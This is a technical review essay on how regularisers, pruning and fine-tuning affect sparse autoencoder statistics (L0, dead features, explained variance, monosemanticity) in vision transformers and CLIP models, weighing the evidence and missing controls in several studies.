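The training view offers another possible explanation. Ranka and colleagues report a single L1 coefficient and a single learning rate, and they don't mention resampling, AuxK or any other remedy for dead features. Retuning the SAE for the smoothed models might revive the 58 dead features. The increase matters little in any case, because 96% of the dictionary is alive even with the strongest penalty. It is 19-fold only because almost no features were dead to begin with.

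### Does the change survive correction for mean and rank?

The number of principal directions that capture 95% of the variance fell from 166.7 to 142.3 out of 384, which supports the geometry view. The SAEs take their input from the same output whose weights the penalty smooths, so this drop is close to a direct effect of the penalty.

The outputs of two neighbouring units, w₁·x and w₂·x, differ by (w₁ − w₂)·x, so a penalty that shrinks w₁ − w₂ makes the outputs more alike. Suppose x has two independent entries, each with variance 1. If w₁ is (1, 0) and w₂ is (0, 1), the outputs vary equally in two directions. If smoothing changes the weights to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), 90% of the variance lies in the direction where both outputs rise and fall together, and the effective rank drops from 2 to about 1.4.

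No information is lost in this example, because a later layer could still recover both entries of x from the two outputs. But in an SAE with a fixed L1 penalty, contributions along the weaker direction would fall below λ/2 more often, which would lower L0. L0 can therefore fall because the smoothing penalty has made units more alike, even if the transformer distinguishes as many things as before.

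*TopoNets* provides evidence for the same effect on rank. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, which, like effective rank, is high when many directions share the variance. It was lower in networks with a smoother layout (correlation of −0.85 across their vision models and −0.96 across their language models).

L0 doesn't simply follow the number of directions, though. At α = 0.1, the number of directions fell by 8.3 while L0 rose by 32.5. The penalty also applied in all 12 layers, but in a layer-by-layer comparison with one seed, the gap in L0 first appeared in layer 3 and was widest in layer 10. If smoothing a layer's weights were enough to lower L0, the first two layers should show a gap too, unless the penalty changed their weights less.

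The drop in rank is a weaker explanation for the dead features. Simon and colleagues attribute deaths from low rank to competition for the k places in a TopK SAE, and an SAE with an L1 penalty has no such competition. If an L1 SAE produced the dead-feature counts, a more likely geometric cause is a large mean relative to the spread, which outlier severity γ measures.

A modest change in γ would be enough. In an untrained SAE, a feature fires on fewer than 0.1% of tokens if its constant shift is below zero by more than 3.09 standard deviations of its signal. Under the same assumptions as the earlier formulas for feature death, the expected share of such features is Φ(−3.09/γ), which is 0.2% when γ is about 1.1 and 3.8% when γ is about 1.7. SAE training would alter these shares, so they only indicate how small a change in γ could matter.

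Smoothing could plausibly cause a change of this size. It reduces the differences between neighbouring units, which carry part of the signal, but doesn't change any average activation the units share. The fall from 166.7 to 142.3 directions doesn't help to check this, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first. Neither the main text of the smoothing study nor its appendices report γ or mention centring or rescaling each model's activations.

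Differences in scale are a less obvious explanation. If the inputs to the projection stayed the same size, weights 27% larger would tend to produce larger activations, which would raise L0 under a fixed L1 penalty, but L0 fell. However, larger weights don't guarantee larger outputs, and Ranka and colleagues don't report the size of the activations.

### Does it merely follow accuracy?

The models with the strongest penalty were 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the unpenalised ones. Ranka and colleagues found that L0 increased with accuracy across all nine models, with accuracy accounting for 72% of the variation in L0 in a linear fit (R² = 0.72, p = 0.004). They acknowledge that this is a problem for their interpretation.

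A high R² doesn't prove that accuracy drives L0, because a strong penalty that lowers both would make them correlate across these models even if neither affected the other. Still, the correlation means the comparison can't separate an effect of smoothing from an effect of being a slightly worse model. Ranka and colleagues therefore offer two arguments that accuracy isn't the whole explanation.

At α = 0.1, L0 rose although the activations varied in fewer directions. The paper concludes that L0 captures more than dimensionality. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether L0 follows accuracy. The models with α = 0.1 were 0.2 points more accurate than the unpenalised ones, so a higher L0 is also what we would expect if L0 follows accuracy.

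Their other argument is that two of the three models with α = 1.0 have a lower L0 than the line predicts, by 54 and 37. The third model's L0 is 21 higher than predicted. If each model were equally likely to fall above or below the line, at least two of the three would fall below it half the time. Ranka and colleagues call the pattern suggestive but not conclusive.

The same numbers support a better argument, which the paper doesn't make. The three models' L0 values are at most about 8 apart, yet their distances from the line differ by as much as 75. The line must therefore predict L0 values at least 67 apart for these models because their accuracies differ. Among models with the same penalty, L0 doesn't seem to follow accuracy.

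This argument has a weakness too. Each accuracy is measured on 5,000 validation images, so its standard error is about 0.7 points. The differences in accuracy between seeds may therefore be mostly noise, and there is no reason to expect L0 to correlate with it.

TinyViT provides a little more evidence against the accuracy explanation. At α = 0.38, its accuracy was 47.0%, almost the same as the 47.2% without a penalty, but L0 fell from 444.9 to 437.5. At α = 0.1, accuracy was a full point lower and L0 hardly changed, at 443.7. However, each setting had only one model, and changes this small could easily come from the random seed. The share of dead features varied between 1.4% and 2.9% with no clear trend.

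Deb and colleagues had a similar problem interpreting dimensionality, because their smoother networks were also less accurate. In their vision models, dimensionality correlated at 0.64 with accuracy (p = 0.06) and −0.85 with smoothness (p = 0.0034). They conclude that layout, not accuracy, is responsible for the differences in dimensionality, but these correlations are too similar in size to rule accuracy out with so few networks. The language model results support their conclusion better, with correlations of 0.37 for accuracy and −0.96 for smoothness.

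Lower accuracy therefore remains a possible explanation for the fall in L0, but a weaker one than an R² of 0.72 suggests. Ranka and colleagues say that a comparison at equal accuracy would resolve the issue and leave it for future work. The easiest such comparison would use an unpenalised model from earlier in training, when its accuracy had reached 59.6%. An unfinished model may differ from a finished one in other ways, so it would be better to add a second comparison that lowers accuracy by some means other than smoothing.

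### Does it bring clearer features?

Ranka and colleagues measured monosemanticity by how unevenly a unit's activation is distributed over the 100 classes:

M = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of this distribution, and H_max = ln 100 is its largest possible value. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1, one that responds equally to ten classes and to no others scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 100 scores 0.

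The average for neurons was 0.234 without smoothing and 0.236 at α = 1.0, a difference well within the noise. The share of neurons above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 neurons that is an increase from one to three.

SAE features scored even lower. In the SAE with 1,536 features, they averaged 0.021 without smoothing and 0.026 at α = 1.0, and none exceeded 0.3. A unit that responds equally to 91 of the 100 classes would score about 0.021, while one that responds equally to 34 would score about 0.234, the neurons' average. The SAE features were thus less selective than the neurons that the SAE is supposed to disentangle, although the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of images. This result is unsurprising if most features fire on most tokens.

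Smoothing did not make features clearer by this measure. This counts against the storage view, but only weakly, because the test could hardly have detected an improvement. An SAE this dense is unlikely to isolate individual concepts in any of the nine models. Classes may also be too coarse a measure, as Ranka and colleagues point out. A feature for fur or wheels could have a clear meaning and still respond to dozens of classes.

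They cite the rise in the patching ratio as evidence that smoothing made the models easier to interpret in a way that scores for single neurons can't detect. The ratio shows that the neurons most active for a class have a larger effect on the output, relative to random ones. It is less certain whether that helps anyone understand the model, since each of those neurons still responds to many classes. It is unsurprising that the neurons' scores stayed flat, since a penalty that makes neighbours more alike does not push either of them to become more selective.

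Ranka and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the monosemanticity score of Pach, Karthik and colleagues, which compares the images that activate a feature and doesn't rely on classes. The repeat would be worth doing, but on an SAE with a much lower L0.

### The missing controls

The geometry view currently best explains the fall in L0, because the penalty makes units more alike and the activations did vary in fewer directions. The rise in dead features could come from the geometry, the SAE's training or a loss of concepts, and the data don't strongly support any one of these.

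Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty without training another transformer. For each of the nine existing models, they could measure γ, run the centring and whitening test described earlier, and train new SAEs on activations rescaled to the same average length, with the penalty and learning rate tuned for each model.

The reconstruction error of the new SAEs, which Ranka and colleagues don't give for theirs, would also need to be reported. If a smoothed model still needed fewer active features at the same explained variance after these corrections, that would be much better evidence for the storage view, especially if its features also had clearer meanings.

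Retraining SAEs can't show whether spatial smoothing in particular is responsible. Positions on the grid are arbitrary labels before training begins, and an SAE doesn't use them. It depends only on how the units' activations vary together, so another regulariser that made the activations vary in fewer directions might lower L0 in the same way without giving the network a layout.

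## Whether weight decay, pruning and fine-tuning move the counts the same way

Almost everyone who trains a vision transformer uses weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its value at every training step. In the small transformers that Stevinson and colleagues studied, stronger weight decay made the activations vary in far fewer directions, which on the geometry view should leave more SAE features dead. Yet a study presented at an ICML 2026 workshop found that SAEs did worse on transformers trained with very little weight decay.

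### Weight decay on traffic signs

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* trained 64 copies of ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, on traffic-sign datasets with varied hyperparameters. Weight decay affected the SAEs more than the other hyperparameters did. A matched comparison of weight-decay values showed a sharp threshold near 0.01. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of features below that value, and more diverse features appeared above it.

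Only the abstract of this study seems to be public. It doesn't report dead-feature counts, L0 or the SAE design. If the SAEs were TopK, L0 would have been the same on both sides of the threshold.

Across the 64 models, fewer dead features and higher monosemanticity went with better cross-entropy recovery in deep layers. To measure recovery, researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the transformer and see how much its loss rises. A common formula is

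recovery = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L_removed is the loss when zeros or averages replace the activations. If the loss is 0.2 normally, 3.8 with the activations removed and 0.6 with the reconstruction, recovery is 3.2/3.6, or 89%. Explained variance weights every direction by its variance, whereas recovery depends on how much the transformer uses it. An SAE that misses a weak direction can therefore score well on explained variance and badly on recovery if the classifier relies on that direction.

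The correlation doesn't show that dead features harm recovery, because weight decay differed between the models and could have changed both the number of dead features and recovery. The matched comparison is better evidence that weight decay has an effect.

However, a weight decay of 0.01 is low for a vision transformer. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) reports that, for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with weight decay from 0.2 to 0.5, the length of the weight vector fell by 38% over that range while accuracy stayed between 74.2% and 74.7%. By that standard, the models below the threshold had almost no weight decay. The traffic-sign result is therefore evidence that too little regularisation hurts an SAE, but it may not apply to adding more to a transformer that already has the usual amount.

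The threshold probably also depends on the training schedule. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for vision transformers, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηω at every step, where η is the learning rate and ω is the weight decay. If η is 0.001 and ω is 0.01, this shrinks a weight by 10% over 10,000 steps and by 63% over 100,000, so the threshold could be lower in a longer run. This calculation doesn't explain why the threshold is sharp, since the shrinkage grows smoothly with ω.

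In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compared 60 SAEs on five vision transformers of the same size, using the same ImageNet images. They report that the choice of transformer accounted for most of the variance in their results, which also suggests that the transformer can matter more than the SAE's settings. But pretrained transformers can differ in much more than regularisation, so this doesn't show that weight decay was the cause.

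### Why weight decay might help where smoothing hurts

Strong spatial smoothing raised the share of dead features from 0.2% to 3.8%, so these two regularisers seem to have opposite effects. The reasons below are conjectures, because neither study tested them.

Weight decay may reduce the constant offset in the activations. It shrinks the largest weights most in absolute terms, including any that produce an outlier dimension. Simon and colleagues found that an SAE trained on activations with a large offset uses nearly the same features on every token, which resembles the reuse below the threshold. Even if outlier severity γ stayed the same, smaller weights could shorten the mean activation vector, so the SAE's bias would reach it sooner during training.

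Smoothing penalises only differences between neighbours, so it doesn't shrink large weights they share. If a shared offset kills features, weight decay could reduce the number of dead features while smoothing increased it.

Weight decay could instead increase the number of dead features through its effect on rank. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) reports that training with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay biases networks towards low-rank weight matrices, and its experiments include a small vision transformer. Low-rank weights can confine a layer's output to few directions, and so leave more features dead in a TopK SAE. Going from no weight decay to a little might mainly remove the offset, while going from a moderate amount to a lot might mainly reduce the rank. The dead count would then fall at first and rise later. Measuring γ and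 effective rank in the 64 existing transformers would be an easy way to check the first part of this explanation, and a sweep up to much stronger weight decay could check the second.

The two results may also differ because the SAEs in the smoothing study were probably very dense. A small rise in dead features in those SAEs is hard to compare with the collapse in variety reported in the traffic-sign study.

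### Pruning and its fine-tuned control

Pruning permanently sets many of a trained transformer's weights to zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, a 12-block vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The main method, Wanda, removes the weights feeding each output unit that have the smallest product of weight size and input activation. Zhang then fine-tuned the pruned models for two epochs to recover their accuracy.

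Fine-tuning changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy in the same way. Comparing a pruned model with this copy gives a fairer estimate of the effect of pruning than comparing it with the original.

Zhang trained one BatchTopK SAE per model on the CLS token after the last block. The settings were identical across models and included k = 128, 24,576 features and AuxK.

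| DeiT-III model | Accuracy | Explained variance | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 99.25% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned, unpruned | 81.6% | 96.14% | 75.5% |
| 10% of weights removed | 81.5% | 95.96% | 75.0% |
| 30% removed | 81.7% | 96.04% | 75.2% |
| 50% removed | 81.6% | 95.39% | 73.0% |
| 70% removed | 80.4% | 94.06% | 68.3% |

The share of dead features was 17.6 percentage points lower in the model with 70% of its weights removed than in the original model. Fine-tuning alone, which served as the control, accounts for 10.4 of those points. Removing up to 30% of the weights made almost no further difference, and the other 7.2 points appeared only with heavier pruning.

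The choice of tokens mattered more than either. When Zhang trained an SAE on all tokens of the original model, 37% of its features were dead, 49 percentage points fewer than in the CLS-only SAE. Results for the CLS-only SAEs also varied greatly with depth. After the fourth block, only about 17 features (0.07%) were alive. An average of 16 fired per image, so nearly every live feature fired on nearly every image, and together these features explained 99.98% of the variance. L0 was far below k because so few features were alive.

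Fewer dead features did not mean better features. Zhang measured how well the 50 most active features for each of 100 classes separate that class from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average was 0.687 for the original model, 0.673 after fine-tuning and 0.661 with 70% of the weights removed. In DeiT-B, a related transformer, pruning also lowered this score, but fine-tuning raised it.

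Zhang warns that these comparisons reflect both the model and how well its SAE fits, because the SAEs reconstruct the pruned models' activations less well. In a separate test of settings on the original model, even an SAE with k = 32 explained 98.7% of the variance, more than an SAE with k = 128 explained on any fine-tuned or pruned model. A lower class score after pruning could therefore come from a worse reconstruction, a change in what the model represents, or both.

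As a control, Zhang trained a second SAE on the original model, and its features scored 0.687 again. Random differences between training runs therefore probably don't explain the drop to 0.661. But both of these SAEs were trained on the same easily reconstructed activations, so the control can't show whether the drop comes from changes in the pruned model or from its SAE's poorer fit. Separating the two would require comparing SAEs with equal explained variance, by lowering k for the original model or raising it for the pruned one. Zhang also doesn't report how many features were dead in the second SAE, so we don't know how much that count varies between runs.

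Poorer reconstruction might itself explain why more features stayed alive. When 128 features capture 99.25% of the variance, the residual leaves little for a dead feature to learn, even with AuxK. When they capture 94%, about eight times as much variance is left. This is also a conjecture, but it suggests that having 86% of features dead in the original model did little harm to reconstruction. In that model, neither doubling the dictionary from 12,288 to 24,576 features nor doubling it again to 49,152 measurably improved explained variance.

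### Reading a fine-tuned model through the original SAE

Zhang trained a new SAE for every model. Researchers can also train one SAE on the original model and apply it unchanged to the modified one, which keeps each feature's direction fixed and lets them compare that feature's activations in the two models.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use such an SAE both to guide fine-tuning and to examine the result. Their starting problem is that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but often lowers it on unusual images, such as drawings of the same objects. They first train a TopK SAE on the image embeddings of the original CLIP, with 2,048 features and k = 16. They then fine-tune CLIP with two extra penalties:

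resid = ‖Δr − DΔz‖²

add = average of |zᵢ| over all features, counting only those that did not fire in the original model

Here Δr is the change in an image's embedding and Δz is the change in its SAE activations. The first penalty keeps changes within what the SAE's decoder can express. The second discourages activating features that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning. Since k is fixed, the model can adapt mainly by changing the strengths of the 16 features that were already active.

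Morelli and colleagues compared this with L2-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises ‖Δr‖² without using the SAE. Overlap in the table below is the average share of active features that two models have in common on the same image. The paper doesn't give a formula for entropy, but the values are just under ln 16 = 2.77, so it is probably the entropy of each image's activation shares. If so, its exponential is an effective number of active features.

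| CLIP model | Explained variance | Overlap with original | Entropy | Effective active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 1.00 | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −28% | 0.19 | 2.67 | 14.4 |
| L2-regularised | 77% | 0.67 | 2.60 | 13.5 |
| SAE-guided | 75% | 0.78 | 2.36 | 10.6 |

SAE-guided fine-tuning kept more of the original features than the L2 penalty did and concentrated activation in fewer of them. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-guided fine-tuning, the schooner feature was still active but weaker, and the pirate-ship feature was the strongest. L0 doesn't capture this kind of change because k is 16 for all four models. Morelli and colleagues don't report dead features.

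The higher overlap is partly built in, because the second penalty directly discourages new features as measured by the same SAE. The L2 penalty's overlap of 0.67 is more notable, because that method doesn't use an SAE. A stronger L2 penalty would presumably have raised the overlap further, since a model that doesn't change has an overlap of 1. Both methods reached about 83% accuracy on ImageNet, and their average accuracy on four collections of unusual images was 64.6% with SAE guidance and 64.5% with the L2 penalty.

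### One SAE for both models or one for each?

In the row for plain fine-tuning, the shared SAE has an explained variance of −28%, which means that it reconstructs the embeddings worse than a constant guess at their mean. An SAE that fails this badly can't distinguish a lost concept from one that has moved to another direction. The overlap of 0.19 therefore doesn't establish Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that plain fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts.

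If fine-tuning rotated every activation vector and the next weights undid the rotation, the model would behave as before, but the old SAE would reconstruct the activations poorly and many of its features might appear dead. A new SAE with its weights rotated to match would have the same L0, dead features and explained variance as the old one had before fine-tuning.

A new SAE, by contrast, may learn different features merely because it started from different random weights, and its features don't correspond one to one with the old ones. It may also fit its model better or worse than the old SAE fit the original. In Zhang's case, it isn't clear how much of the change in dead features came from changes in the transformer's concepts and how much from the fit of the new SAEs.

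Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) discuss the same choice in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* and use both methods. To find a feature from one stage of training at another stage, they first apply the old SAE, then search for the most similar feature in a new one, and keep the higher of the two similarity scores. This is sensible for tracking a feature, since either method can miss it, but it doesn't yield a single dead count for comparing two models.

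For that purpose, a shared SAE is useful as long as it explains nearly as much variance on the modified model as on the original. That condition holds for the two regularised versions of CLIP but not for the plainly fine-tuned one. When a shared SAE doesn't meet this condition, training new SAEs is the only reasonable option, and researchers should train several per model to measure how much the counts vary by chance.

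### Live features during training

Järve and colleagues also provide some evidence on how the number of dead features changes during a vision transformer's training. They trained a 12-layer ViT-Tiny on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.05. At many checkpoints, they trained a BatchTopK SAE on the CLS token after every layer, with 960 features and k = 32. They normalised the length of the inputs and didn't resample dead features.

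They count a feature as dead if it fires on at most 50 of the 50,000 test images (0.1%). The average feature fires on 3.3% of images, so this cut-off is less severe than in SAEs with huge dictionaries. But the test set has 50 images of each class, so a feature that fired on every image of one class and on nothing else would count as dead.

Järve and colleagues show the count for each SAE only in a chart. A separate table of the features they classified gives totals for four epochs:

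| Epoch | Active features | Specific to one class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 |

Totals above 960 must combine SAEs from more than one layer. If each row combines the same number of SAEs, the number of active features grew by 70% between the first epoch and the last, and the share specific to one class rose from 8% to 33%. So a transformer can have more dead SAE features just because it is less far along in training, and a regulariser that slows learning could raise the dead count for this reason alone. This complicates the proposed follow-up to the smoothing study, which would use an early checkpoint of an unregularised model to control for accuracy, because that checkpoint may also have extra dead features.

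The SAEs' test loss was also higher in deeper layers and at later epochs, much like the number of live features. Järve and colleagues suggest that the representations become more complex and harder to reconstruct. The DeiT-III SAEs fit this pattern, since they had fewer dead features when they explained less of the variance, and so do the TopK SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP's CLS token. For CLS tokens, many dead features therefore often seem to mean that a few features are enough to reconstruct the representation. However, Järve and colleagues trained all their SAEs for 150 epochs, so some of the higher loss may come from stopping before the SAEs for harder representations had converged.

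This seems to conflict with the traffic-sign study, in which fewer dead features were associated with better recovery. Both findings can hold because recovery and explained variance measure different things. A transformer with richer activations could be harder to reconstruct in full, even if its SAE captures more of what the classifier uses.

### Training a model to suit its SAE

Some regularisers may improve SAE results by accident, but developers could also train for better results directly. Researchers did this with a tiny language model by adding SAE losses to its training loss. The model had four layers and 64 dimensions and learned to predict the characters of Shakespeare's works. The researchers trained SAEs before and after every block alongside it, with a target L0 of about 10, so the model learned to produce activations that a few features could reconstruct.

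The researchers divided the reconstruction loss by the length of the activations, because the model could otherwise have lowered this loss by shrinking all its activations. They then trained new SAEs on this model and on an ordinary one. At an L0 of about 50, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the loss less in the specially trained model, although the benefit was unreliable in one layer. Without this substitution, the specially trained model's loss was also slightly lower, possibly because the added terms reduced overfitting.

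The need to divide by length shows how easily a model can satisfy such a loss without becoming clearer. The model could also do this in ways that are harder to block. It could stop representing rare concepts, or it could use one direction for several concepts that often occur together, so that one feature covers them all. Either change would lower L0 at the same reconstruction error. The researchers acknowledge that the model could combine concepts. They saw no sign of this when working with the features, but they didn't test for it systematically.

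Training new SAEs was useful because it shows that the benefit doesn't depend on the particular SAEs that trained with the model. But the new SAEs are trained for the same combination of few active features and low error. Once a model has also been trained for that combination, a good L0 at a given error mostly confirms that the training worked. To learn whether the model is easier to understand, researchers need a measure that was not part of the loss, such as the similarity of the inputs that activate each feature, or whether people can predict what the model will do from its active features.

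The same applies to overlap in SAE-guided fine-tuning, where the choice of SAE, including its L0, also affects the resulting transformer. When Morelli and colleagues doubled k (the SAE's L0) from 16 to 32 without retuning the penalties, accuracy on one set of difficult photographs fell from 52.6% to 46.3%, below the original CLIP's 50.0%.
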